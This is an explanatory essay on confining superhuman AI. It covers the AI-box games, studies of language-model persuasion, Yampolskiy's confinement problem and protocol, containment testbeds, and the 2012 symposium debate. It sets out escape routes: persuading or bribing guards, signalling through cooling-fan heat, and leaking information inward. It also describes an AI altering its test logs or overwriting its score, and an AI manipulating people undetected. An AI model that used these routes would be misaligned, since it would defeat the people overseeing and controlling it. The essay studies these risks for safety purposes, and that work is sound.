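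Other differences from real custody make the game easier for the AI player in some ways and harder in others. It is easier because one person can authorise the release alone and cannot check anything independently, and because releasing the AI harms nobody. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can also skip to the end of the week. The game is harder because only an open, voluntary release counts, and because the promised cures are imaginary. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who was physically able to release the AI but not entitled to, but said he did not have time to run them.

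A gatekeeper who stands to lose thousands of dollars has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with AI, and two of the three people in that position did refuse. Real guards would also have outside reasons, like keeping their jobs and avoiding prosecution. The high-stakes games may therefore resemble real custody more closely than the first two games, although three games are too few to establish that the stakes changed the outcome.

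### How persuasive AI systems are now

Yudkowsky had to play the AI himself because no machine in 2002 could hold such a conversation. Researchers can now test real systems on thousands of people. In the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

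Giving the models information about the person they were talking to made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. That is some evidence against relying on Chalmers's rule that nothing about humans should leak in, at least where the AI already knows a great deal about people in general. The researchers also compared conversations with a single 200-word message that participants read without replying. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, so the message still had about two-thirds of their effect. Stopping a gatekeeper from replying would therefore weaken the AI's influence but leave most of it.

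How AI compares with people has been less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons and found almost no average difference, 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a confidence interval that included zero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models against much stronger opponents, who competed for cash prizes. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people who competed against AI in the paper's first two studies did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with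 a human.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words every 90 seconds, roughly a debater's pace. A gatekeeper could impose the same limit on a confined AI. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the unrestricted one, and they moved opinion by nearly 10 points. The narrow channel reduced the AI to the level of an expert human, and Yudkowsky won three of his games at that level.

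When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for confinement than for elections, because a gatekeeper who changes their mind a month after releasing an AI may not be able to get it back.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether experience helps. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. An AI adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded them 21 percent of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48 percent of the time when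 they did not. Gatekeepers could check a confined AI's answers about chemistry by running the experiments, but its assurances that it was safe to release would be harder to check, because gatekeepers might learn the correct answer only after releasing it.

### From changing an opinion to opening the door

Agreeing more strongly with a policy is very different from releasing a dangerous machine, but some recent experiments also measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Separately, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person,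 while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

Across the models and instructions that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared, however, success at changing attitudes did not predict success at getting signatures. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. If guards behave in the same way, the guard most likely to be persuaded to release the AI is one who already half believes that it ought to be free. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by choosing guards without such sympathies and checking periodically whether they have developed any.

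Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about money. But how often it behaved manipulatively did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A supervisor who counted suspicious remarks in the transcripts might therefore miss the conversations in which the model had succeeded.

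None of these experiments required anyone to break a rule. The participants had no duty to refuse, no training and no colleagues watching, and they gave up little by providing a signature or a few pence. In the petition studies, the AI also had instructions to hide its purpose, whereas a guard would know that a confined AI might try to get out. An average shift of 12 points on a 100-point scale does not mean a 12 percent chance of release. These figures probably overstate how easily a short conversation could persuade a professional guard.

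The rule for release matters as much as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper may release the AI once convinced that it is safe, as people on the 2002 mailing list proposed, the AI only has to change the gatekeeper's opinion, and current systems are good at changing opinions. If release requires two people to sign and the AI to pass tests that its designers fixed in advance, somebody also has to break the rules. The experiments provide little evidence about how often that would happen.

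A small risk per conversation adds up, because the AI needs to succeed only once. If each day's conversation has an independent 1 percent chance of persuading a guard to release the AI, the chance of at least one release over 100 days is 63 percent. If two guards must agree on the same day, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of giving in, that falls to about 1 percent. But two guards who read the same messages and discuss them are unlikely to decide independently, so the second guard would add less protection than this calculation suggests.

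## Yampolskiy's AI confinement problem

Roman Yampolskiy came to the study of superhuman AI from computer security. He founded the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville and has also worked on digital forensics. He contributed *Leakproofing the singularity* to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's essay.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yampolskiy defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to a confined environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from a "confinement authority". An AI that breaks this restriction has escaped.

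The idea of confinement and the names of the two channels come from Lampson. Yampolskiy changed most of the rest:

| | Lampson | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Thing to confine | Any program that handles a customer's data | An AI, possibly a superintelligent one |
| Who needs protection | The customer, from the program's owner | People outside, from the AI |
| Direction of the restriction | Outward | Both ways |
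| Channels | Storage, legitimate, covert | Legitimate, covert |
| Who decides what may pass | The program's caller | A confinement authority |
| Name for a failure | Leak | Escape |

Leaving out storage channels makes little difference, since later security researchers usually counted them as covert channels. The change in who needs protection matters more. In Lampson's problem, confinement works if the customer's secret does not leak. A confined AI may hold no secrets, and its guards want to stop any information that would help it get out or do harm. They can't label that information in advance the way an army labels a file.

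The definition covers exchanges of information, so it applies to information going in as well as coming out, as Chalmers wanted. A technician who gave the AI a newspaper without permission would breach the confinement even if the AI never replied.

The confinement authority has no exact counterpart in Lampson's scheme, where the caller decides what goes into each channel and the supervisor, a piece of software, enforces the decision. Yampolskiy's definition doesn't specify who the authority is or how it should decide. If the AI persuaded the authority to connect it to the internet, the connection would be authorised, so on a literal reading the AI would not have escaped. Yampolskiy can't have meant this, because he lists social engineering among the ways to escape. One way to repair the definition would be to count an authorisation only if it follows rules that people set beforehand.

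Lampson used the word "escape" only in passing, for a misbehaving program's attempt to get around its limits. Yampolskiy's definition sets no minimum size for an escape, so it covers both an AI that reveals one unauthorised bit through the load on a shared processor and one that copies itself to another country. This is a reasonable target for a designer, who can't know which bit will matter, but it is less useful for describing a failure afterwards. Computers give off heat and radio waves that depend on what they are calculating, so under this definition an AI could escape whenever somebody nearby measured these emissions without permission.

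### Who drew on Lampson

Vinge wrote about "confinement" in 1993 and Chalmers about "leaks" in 2010, but neither cites Lampson, so their reference lists give no evidence that they took these terms from him. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on the dangers of AI, presents Vinge as drawing heavily on Good, and Chalmers cites Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers remarked that it was interesting to see the antecedents of the issue in Lampson's work, which suggests that he had not started from Lampson himself. Of the main writers on confining a superhuman machine, only Yampolskiy based his argument on Lampson's 1973 note.

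Security researchers came to doubt perfect confinement because they kept finding covert channels, while Vinge and Chalmers came to doubt it because they thought a clever AI could influence the people guarding it. Since these reasons are separate, the two literatures together give more reason for doubt than either does alone. Chalmers had read Vinge, though, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence.

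### Hazardous intelligent software

Yampolskiy also named the thing inside the confined environment, calling it hazardous intelligent software. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) reprints the passage that introduces the term. It begins with the ordinary programs that run stock trading, nuclear power plants and traffic lights, where one serious design flaw could cause a disaster. Yampolskiy considers viruses, spyware and other programs written to do harm more dangerous still. If such a program ever became truly intelligent, he writes, the consequences "unquestionably would be disastrous".

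Pistono and Yampolskiy relate this to what Bostrom calls an "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the threat comes mainly from the sophistication of the program's thinking rather than from any machinery it controls at the start. Taking away an AI's robot arm and network cable would therefore remove only part of the danger.

Analysts routinely run new computer viruses in a sandbox to see what they do, which suggests a way to study hazardous intelligent software. Such software, however, might study the analyst and devise a new plan. A typical virus only carries out a plan its author has already finished, though it may stay inactive if it detects the sandbox.

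Yampolskiy's protocol can protect people from the mistakes of careful builders, and perhaps help them study a captured AI that someone else built, but it can't make a careless or hostile builder adopt it. A criminal who builds a malicious AI on purpose, for example, has no reason to confine it.

### Earlier proposals and possible ways out

*Leakproofing the singularity* discusses three earlier proposals. The first is to confine superhuman machines, an idea that Yampolskiy, like Vinge, credits to Drexler. The second is Bostrom's Oracle AI, which is only permitted to answer questions, and the third is Chalmers's virtual world.

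In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a broader review of ideas for coping with superintelligence, Yampolskiy (2012) reports a general consensus that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined. He cites Vinge, Chalmers and Yudkowsky as evidence, and thinks Yudkowsky's role-playing games did the most to discredit confinement. Three writers are weak evidence of a general consensus, and it is doubtful that Chalmers shared this view, since he recommended an imperfect virtual world.

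The review also covers proposals that resemble confinement without using the name. One is a law requiring that an AI's memory be erased after every job. Another is Stuart Armstrong's chain of AI systems, with the most powerful at the top, each one below it a little weaker, and the last at about human level. Each system would judge whether the one above it was trustworthy and report downwards, so people could indirectly monitor a mind they couldn't understand. Armstrong acknowledged that meaning might get lost on the way down, or that a weaker system might misjudge a stronger one. If that happened, people would have to shut down every AI in the chain and start again.

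Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, returns to the confinement problem in a chapter that sorts the possible ways out into six kinds:

- **Social engineering.** The AI persuades, bribes or threatens somebody who can help it.
- **System resources.** It uses its own hardware in a way the designers never intended.
- **Beyond current physics.** It exploits an effect that scientists have not discovered yet.
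- **Pseudoscientific attacks.** It uses powers, such as telepathy, that science doesn't recognise.
- **External causes.** Something outside breaks the confinement, such as a raid by sympathisers.
- **In-leaking.** It learns things about the outside world that help it plan.

Only attacks on system resources clearly belong to Lampson's subject. Telepathy is a strange entry for a work on computer security. In the earlier review, Yampolskiy refers to experiments in which human consciousness supposedly influenced random number generators, a result few scientists accept.

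Unknown physics is a more reasonable worry. A jailer in 1800 who searched every letter and visitor could not have guarded against a radio, and engineers today cannot test a defence against an effect that nobody has discovered. Lampson's list of channels was finite, but nobody can complete a list that has to include undiscovered channels, so even perfect engineering could not guarantee confinement. This doesn't show that any such channel exists, or that an AI on an ordinary computer could use it.

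### The protocol

Yampolskiy's protocol combines technical barriers with limits on conversation. According to Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), the AI runs inside a virtual machine on a computer with no internet access. If that isn't enough, the operators can slow the processor or regularly reset the machine. Yampolskiy also divides communication into levels, from free conversation to none, and prefers "safe questions", which people could in principle answer without the AI.

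Some of these measures resemble those in Lampson's 1973 note. Resetting the AI makes it forget, like a memoryless program. Limiting it to a few fixed answers is like limiting a bill to four possible amounts. The graded scale has no counterpart in the note, because Lampson did not have to worry about a program persuading people to do things.

The technical barriers are weaker than they look. According to Hot Air, the virtual machine would stop an AI from sending Morse code to human sympathisers by manipulating the computer's cooling fans. It could certainly block direct commands to the fans, but the AI could still control them indirectly, because heavy computation heats the processor and most computers speed up their fans when the processor gets hot. The AI could send a signal by alternating a minute of heavy computation with a minute of idleness. This is Lampson's leak 6, except that the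 receiver is a person in the room rather than a program on the same machine. Operators who anticipated the leak could prevent it by running the fans at a constant speed, or by keeping the load on the processor constant, which is what Lampson meant by masking.

Yampolskiy described a "Catch-22" in which people can't fully test the protocol's security measures until a superintelligent AI exists, but need working measures to develop one safely. He proposed first confining AI systems that were below human level, then updating the measures as the systems improved.

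Testing confinement on a weak AI would work well for some faults and badly for others. If a weak AI can signal through its computer's fans, a stronger one can too, so finding and fixing that fault protects against both. But if a weak AI fails to persuade its guards, they learn very little about whether a strong one would, and they may become overconfident.

### What a delay is worth

Yampolskiy thought it unlikely that a superintelligence could be securely confined in the long term. He offered a protocol that "might delay potential negative effect from the technological singularity" while people benefited from the machine. He hoped the delay would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

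Confining an AI indefinitely is much harder than confining it for a limited time. Suppose a confined AI has a 5 percent chance of escaping each year. It then has about a 60 percent chance of still being confined after 10 years, and less than a 1 percent chance after 100. Such a container would be quite useful to researchers who needed a decade, but of little use to people who wanted to keep the AI confined indefinitely. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each year. If the AI grew more capable while its guards used the same methods, the risk would rise over time.

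Delay and benefit also conflict. The operators could lower the yearly risk by asking fewer questions, but they run the machine for its answers, so they would also benefit less. Yampolskiy's aim does not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that confinement is a useful first line of defence but may give people a false sense of security. For the long term, they favour changing the AI itself, by teaching it human values or giving it a human-like architecture, over confinement or Oracle AI.

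A false sense of security could make confinement do more harm than good. Suppose a good container halves the chance that any one project ends in disaster. If it makes people so confident that they run three times as many projects, the expected number of disasters rises by half. People might also neglect the slower work on an AI's goals because they think the container is enough. Whether they would behave this way depends on their institutions, and the survey's warning does not settle the question. A laboratory that treated its container as likely to fail, and kept working on the AI's goals, would get the protection without the extra risk.

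### From a prison to a test laboratory

Yampolskiy's next work on the subject, *The AGI Containment Problem*, had a more practical purpose. He wrote it with James Babcock of Cornell University and János Kramár of the University of Montreal. Their container was meant for testing an AI rather than just imprisoning it, and the AI's makers might later release, change or abandon it.

In slides on the subject, Babcock describes a container as a computing environment that enforces invariants, conditions that must hold whatever the program inside does. The container runs only the code the researchers want and only where they want it, has no unexpected input or output channels, and keeps accurate log files.

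Lampson, who was concerned only with leaks, had no equivalent of the requirement about log files. For a researcher testing an AI, a wrong result may be the worst outcome. An AI that altered the record of its own test could pass, and people would then release it, even though it had never sent unauthorised data out of the container. Security engineers call this a failure of integrity rather than secrecy. Concern with integrity is perhaps the most useful thing the containment work added to the 2012 definition.

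Extra resources would help an AI with almost any goal, and Babcock's slides add control of the environment it runs in and a good score on tests. Finding a security fault could help with all of them. One of his examples is an AI that plays Mario. Players have shown that a carefully chosen series of button presses in *Super Mario World* can overwrite the game's memory and make the console run a different program. An AI rewarded for high scores could in principle use such a fault to write the score directly, without wanting to escape or knowing that a world exists outside the game.

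The 2012 paper raised concerns about undiscovered physics, but Babcock argues that vulnerabilities "aren't magic". A future AI may find unknown faults, but engineers can work out in advance what types of fault exist and what each would allow. They can limit the damage from a type of fault without finding every example of it. Babcock wants developers to fix individual vulnerabilities in the short term and, in the long term, to fix the architecture so that whole classes of them disappear. The seL4 microkernel is an example of the architectural approach.

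The containment work also treats strictness as a matter of degree, and Babcock cites the 2012 protocol as the strictest policy. *The AGI Containment Problem* argues for containers that are easier to use. A very strict container gives no protection if researchers in a hurry leave it switched off. This is a small-scale version of Vinge's argument from competition, and a practical answer is to make the safe tool nearly as convenient as the unsafe one.

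Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) followed this with guidelines for developers of confinement software. They call for containers that suit programs at every level of intelligence, so that developers can use them before human-level AI exists. A container should let researchers study a program while protecting them against information leaks, social engineering, and cyberattacks from within. Of these, Lampson was concerned only with information leaks. The terminology had also loosened by this time, and they treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms.

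### Yampolskiy's later view

Yampolskiy continued to recommend confinement for a while, with growing reservations. In *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, Armstrong and Yampolskiy adapted the confinement problem to Oracle AI. They call such systems "strictly safer" than AI that can act freely, but not particularly safe, because people could fall into traps, give in to social engineering, or become dependent on the answers. They therefore want further precautions. Dependence is unlike anything in the 2012 definition. If a government came to rely on a confined AI for every important decision, the AI would have a great deal of power even though it had never escaped and every exchange had been authorised.

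Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that partial control would probably not be enough. He illustrates four meanings of "control" with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks exercise would do them good. With each step from explicit to delegated control, the passenger is safer from their own badly chosen orders but has less say in what happens.

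One of Yampolskiy's arguments that complete control of AI is impossible uses a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it disobeys whether it follows the order or refuses. The logic is sound, but it shows only that no machine can carry out every possible order. People control calculators well enough for their purposes even though calculators can't divide by zero. To show that superintelligent AI is dangerous, Yampolskiy needs his other claim, that anything short of full control would be insufficient, and the paradox doesn't support it.

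Control is also a broader aim than confinement. A guard may be able to keep a prisoner locked up without being able to make him do anything. A proof that nobody can fully control an AI's behaviour would therefore not settle whether people could keep it in a sealed computer, if they were willing to give up most of its usefulness.

Yampolskiy has since become more categorical. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Part of the difficulty is that the system would have to stay safe for as long as it existed, through every upgrade and interaction, and a single failure could be irreversible.

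In *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy holds that boxing provides only temporary protection. He points to a recent jailbreak involving several AI agents as early evidence that such systems can evade oversight. He wants developers to build narrow tools for particular problems, such as protein folding, and favours a permanent ban on superintelligence over a pause.

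This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because the 2012 protocol was only meant to buy time. Yampolskiy then hoped researchers would use that time to find a permanent solution. He now thinks there isn't one, and extra time is much less useful to someone who believes that. A reader who still expects a solution, or thinks governments might use the time to agree on a ban, can accept most of his arguments about the limits of control and still see a point in building better containers.

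## How the 2012 symposium answered the leakproof proposal

Yampolskiy's paper was one of 26 replies to Chalmers in a 2012 symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012), the guest editor, recalls in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the idea at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson. The replies filled two issues, and the contributors included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist.

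Yampolskiy was the only contributor to the symposium who wrote about confinement at length. Chalmers wrote a response to the whole symposium, and by his count twelve of the papers dealt mainly with whether advanced AI or a singularity would happen at all. He listed only three, by Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson and Yampolskiy, as mainly about how people should manage the transition. He answered Yampolskiy on confinement in a paragraph of five sentences.

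Two contributors thought people should be discussing other problems. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, was more worried about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave plenty of people for the other problems.

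Several of the other papers bear on the leakproof proposal, although their authors were mostly writing about something else.

### Whether an isolated AI would be intelligent

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, doubted that a sealed world would produce an AI capable enough to need guarding. He thought that a brain does not simply process symbols and that its intelligence is inseparable from its surroundings, so Awret reports that he expected an AI confined to a virtual environment to be much less capable. Heylighen thought that no simulation could reproduce our senses, which evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years.

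If he was right, isolation would protect people mainly by preventing the AI from becoming intelligent. Observers might conclude it was harmless, but they would learn little about what a capable AI would do.

Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, designers can provide them. They could give the AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment as well as its brain. He conceded that this might take more resources. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

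This is a good defence of the claim that AI is possible, but it makes the leakproof proposal harder to carry out. Giving the AI a robot body would remove the safety of the virtual world. If the designers copied our culture into the simulation, they would be telling the AI about humans, which Chalmers wanted to avoid. They could instead wait for the simulation's inhabitants to develop their own culture, but that might take a very long time and a great deal of computing power.

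Language models have since become highly capable without bodies, which counts against the strongest version of Heylighen's view. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are poor evidence that an AI could become equally capable while knowing nothing about us.

### What people outside could observe

Chalmers's plan also requires people to understand what they see in the virtual world. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agreed with nearly everything Chalmers had written but doubted that outsiders could follow an intelligence explosion for long.

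Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, distinguishes two directions an explosion could take. In an outward explosion, computers of a fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. People would compete with the machines for resources and lose. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. This would be less dangerous to people outside, but they would soon be unable to understand it.

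At first, observers could record events inside and play them back slowly. But if the inhabitants lived a thousand times as fast as their observers, one day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch at a human pace, and the recordings would pile up. Hutter thought the recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up, and people could then measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. He doubted that they would still connect these measurements with intelligence.

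He supports this with an argument from information theory. The inhabitants would have good reasons to compress their data, such as saving memory. Compression removes patterns, so perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. A society that grew more intelligent might therefore look more and more like noise from outside.

Chalmers was somewhat more optimistic. He expected even an inward explosion to have effects outside, and thought an outward one might involve brief interaction with people "or alternatively, sudden death". But he agreed that outsiders probably wouldn't observe the whole process.

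The outsiders in Hutter's scenario are in a weaker position than the observers Chalmers had in mind. The inhabitants of Hutter's virtual world design better computers and send out the blueprints, and factories in our world build them. By then the inhabitants are influencing the outside world on a large scale, so the virtual world is not leakproof. The people running a sealed simulation would decide for themselves whether to add hardware and could slow the clock whenever they fell behind. Hutter also considers a virtual world with fixed computing resources, whose inhabitants could not build themselves faster computers. He expects most of what happens there to resemble ordinary social and technological change.

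Noise is also less of an obstacle to observers who own the computer. The inhabitants have to decompress their data to use it, so the program that does this must be somewhere in the machine, and the observers could copy the entire memory. If the inhabitants were AI++, the observers might still be unable to find that program or understand its output. Chalmers already expected his method to stop working at about that level. Hutter gives a further reason, which is that people might be unable to tell whether an AI++ was benign even if it did not try to deceive anyone.

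### Humans as the confined minds

The philosopher Jesse Prinz asked what would follow if humans were the ones inside the simulation. He started from Nick Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run a great many simulations of minds like ours, then most such minds live in simulations, and we probably do too. If there were 999 simulated histories for every original one, with equal populations in each, the chance that we live in the original would be one in a thousand.

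As Chalmers recounts it, Prinz concludes that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and superintelligent beings created us. Prinz expects these beings to face the same problem as the builders of a leakproof world, since we might develop AI++ that threatens them. They would see this danger and probably destroy us before we could develop it.

Chalmers found Bostrom's argument fairly plausible but thought that Prinz had overlooked how most simulations would work. Superintelligent scientists might run millions of universes at once, leave them running overnight, and collect statistics at the end. These simulations would pose little danger to the scientists, because the inhabitants would have no observers to influence and the scientists might also have ways to prevent leaks. Chalmers thought that "the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations", and that most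 simulations would be unobserved.

The reply has a gap, because a simulator who never looks at the simulated worlds could still program the computer to delete any world in which intelligence passed a certain level. To rule this out, Chalmers has to assume that unobserved worlds are so safe that no simulator would bother to delete them.

His example is more useful as a correction to his own 2010 paper, where he had argued that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless because nobody could observe it. His overnight simulations are useful even though very little information comes out of them. An AI inside one might manage to change the single number that its simulation reported, but it would be hard to win anyone's sympathy with one entry in a table of a million. The inhabitants also couldn't learn from the scientists' reaction, because their simulation would have ended by then.

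There is a middle course between watching a virtual world closely and never looking at it. It suits research questions with short answers, such as how often life evolves under certain physical laws. It is much less suitable for Chalmers's main purpose of finding out whether an AI is benign. Observers might agree in advance on a simple measure, such as how often the inhabitants kill one another, but they would learn little from a low rate about how the inhabitants would treat us.

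Yampolskiy himself later linked the question of whether people can confine a superintelligence to whether we are confined and could get out, according to Mindplex's *Surprising new insights on AI superintelligence from the simulation hypothesis*. An argument that no virtual world can hold a superintelligence would also apply to our world if it is virtual, but it would not show that beings of human intelligence could escape.

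### Contracts instead of walls

Hanson thought Chalmers had mostly described a familiar problem. Older generations have always worried that younger, more capable ones will neglect them or abandon their values, and Hanson saw conflict between people and superintelligent machines as another case of this. In rich countries, people guard against neglect by saving for retirement, and strangers usually honour the claims they build up. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, his post on the symposium, Hanson recommends "strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts" as the best protection.

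Under such contracts, people would save while their work was still valuable and live on the savings once machines had overtaken them. They could also leave money to machines on condition that the machines kept certain loyalties. Hanson thought machines would hesitate to break old contracts even if they were not fond of us, because they would need contract law to deal with one another and breaking those contracts could undermine it. Two years earlier he had similarly advised people to make less of the distinction between "them" and "us" and to use much the same institutions to keep the peace between the two groups as within each.

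Hanson's scheme is close to the opposite of confinement. To inherit money or keep a promise to support someone, a machine has to take part in the economy, which a confined one cannot do. Hanson argues that enforcing contracts would be far easier and safer than another of Chalmers's ideas, creating AI with good values that people could prove would persist through every later generation. He may well be right, but that does not show that contracts are safer than a sealed computer.

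Chalmers raised two objections, both based on the difference in power between people and AI+ systems. People may not have enough to offer the systems to make good behaviour worth their while, and the systems may have little reason to respect human law. He noted that encounters between indigenous peoples and invaders are not encouraging. The scheme might work if the machines had values like ours, but then much would depend on giving them the right values, which Hanson had hoped to avoid.

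Hanson partly answers the first objection with compound interest. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years, so even modest savers might eventually have a lot to offer. But the money has value only if the machines recognise the claim to it, so the second objection still applies.

Machines could also harm people without breaking any contract, since stable contract law doesn't protect a minority if the majority changes other laws. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that hyperinflation would wipe out people's savings. The reader also imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and asked on what basis 10 billion humans could object.

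### An AI that guards against other AI

A container restrains only the AI of people who choose to use one, but the AI researcher Goertzel proposed a system that would restrain everyone's. His contribution, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, starts from Chalmers's remark that if no singularity occurs, the most likely reason is that people or AI systems decide against it. Goertzel suggests that they might do this by building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers. It would either prevent a singularity forever or delay it until people knew how to bring about a good one.

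A popular article from the year before, Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives a sketch of the system. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which on Chalmers's scale probably makes it an AI+ rather than an AI++. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

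- It strongly avoids changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It prevents the development of technology that would interfere with its work.
- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- It avoids actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It listens to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
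- It hands over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel dislikes the idea of an AI Nanny and compares it to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary. He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that smaller and smaller groups will be able to do increasing damage with it, and that people will become less able to monitor them. He considers a permanent ban undesirable. He also assumes that a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good singularity.

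The Nanny would have to operate with almost none of the restrictions of confinement. People would deliberately connect a superhuman system to the world's cameras and robots, so a mistake in its goals could be disastrous. Goertzel accepted that the Nanny would carry some risk, and wanted people to get a sense of how it behaved before they gave it much power. Presumably that would mean testing it in confinement, so the Nanny doesn't remove the need for a good container.

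Goertzel was less worried that the Nanny would seize power for itself. He thought Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources applies mainly to systems competing with rivals of similar strength, and the Nanny would have none. But extra resources would be useful to the Nanny even without rivals. Its restraint would depend on whether its programmers had written its goals correctly, which Goertzel called a tough problem without a perfect solution.

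Chalmers objected that a Nanny would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished. A Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it also needs a reliable set of goals. While one group was building it, another would probably finish an ordinary AI at the next level of intelligence. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that governments could organise one. He also warned that a single rogue project that finished first could leave people worse off than if nobody had tried.

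Goertzel had compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The person would easily notice if one of them started to build something dangerous. This is a fair answer if the Nanny is already in charge when the dangerous project begins, but it does not help if the more intelligent AI exists first.

Other critics thought a safe Nanny would be too hard to build. *Nanny AI*, an online summary of the debate, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that building one would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning superhuman AI that reliably stays good for people. If so, Goertzel's shortcut saves little work. He would reply that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly rebuilds itself, and that the Nanny is designed not to rebuild itself in this way.

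Alexey Turchin, who later developed the idea, objected that the Nanny is still superintelligent and not easy to control. His *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. People would no longer need to trust a superhuman mind, but they would have to trust whoever ran the surveillance.

### Whether ever to release it

Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis of confinement and said he had little to add. He hesitated only over Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers thought it "probably inevitable" that somebody would eventually produce an unconfined AI+. If so, he argued, it would presumably be better if the first one were benign.

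Yampolskiy's rule gives an AI less reason to pretend to be safe if no procedure for releasing it exists. He wanted all dealings with the AI to go through simple programs that had no option to release it. The rule also allows for errors in judging an AI, since operators can release a confined AI later but may be unable to recapture a free one.

To defend the rule, however, Yampolskiy has to assume that it would make enough of a difference when other people can build AI too. Even if one laboratory kept its AI locked up forever, a rival could still release another. He also has to assume that successive operators would follow the rule for as long as the machine existed, even when it seemed able to save lives. Since he did not expect confinement to last, the rule makes most sense as a way to prevent deliberate release, which is only one of the ways confinement could fail.

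Chalmers needs different assumptions. The first is that somebody else is likely to produce an unconfined AI+ if the operators do nothing. The second is that the operators can tell a benign AI from one that is pretending. The third is that releasing a benign AI first would reduce the danger from other people's later AIs, for example by helping people to defend themselves against them.

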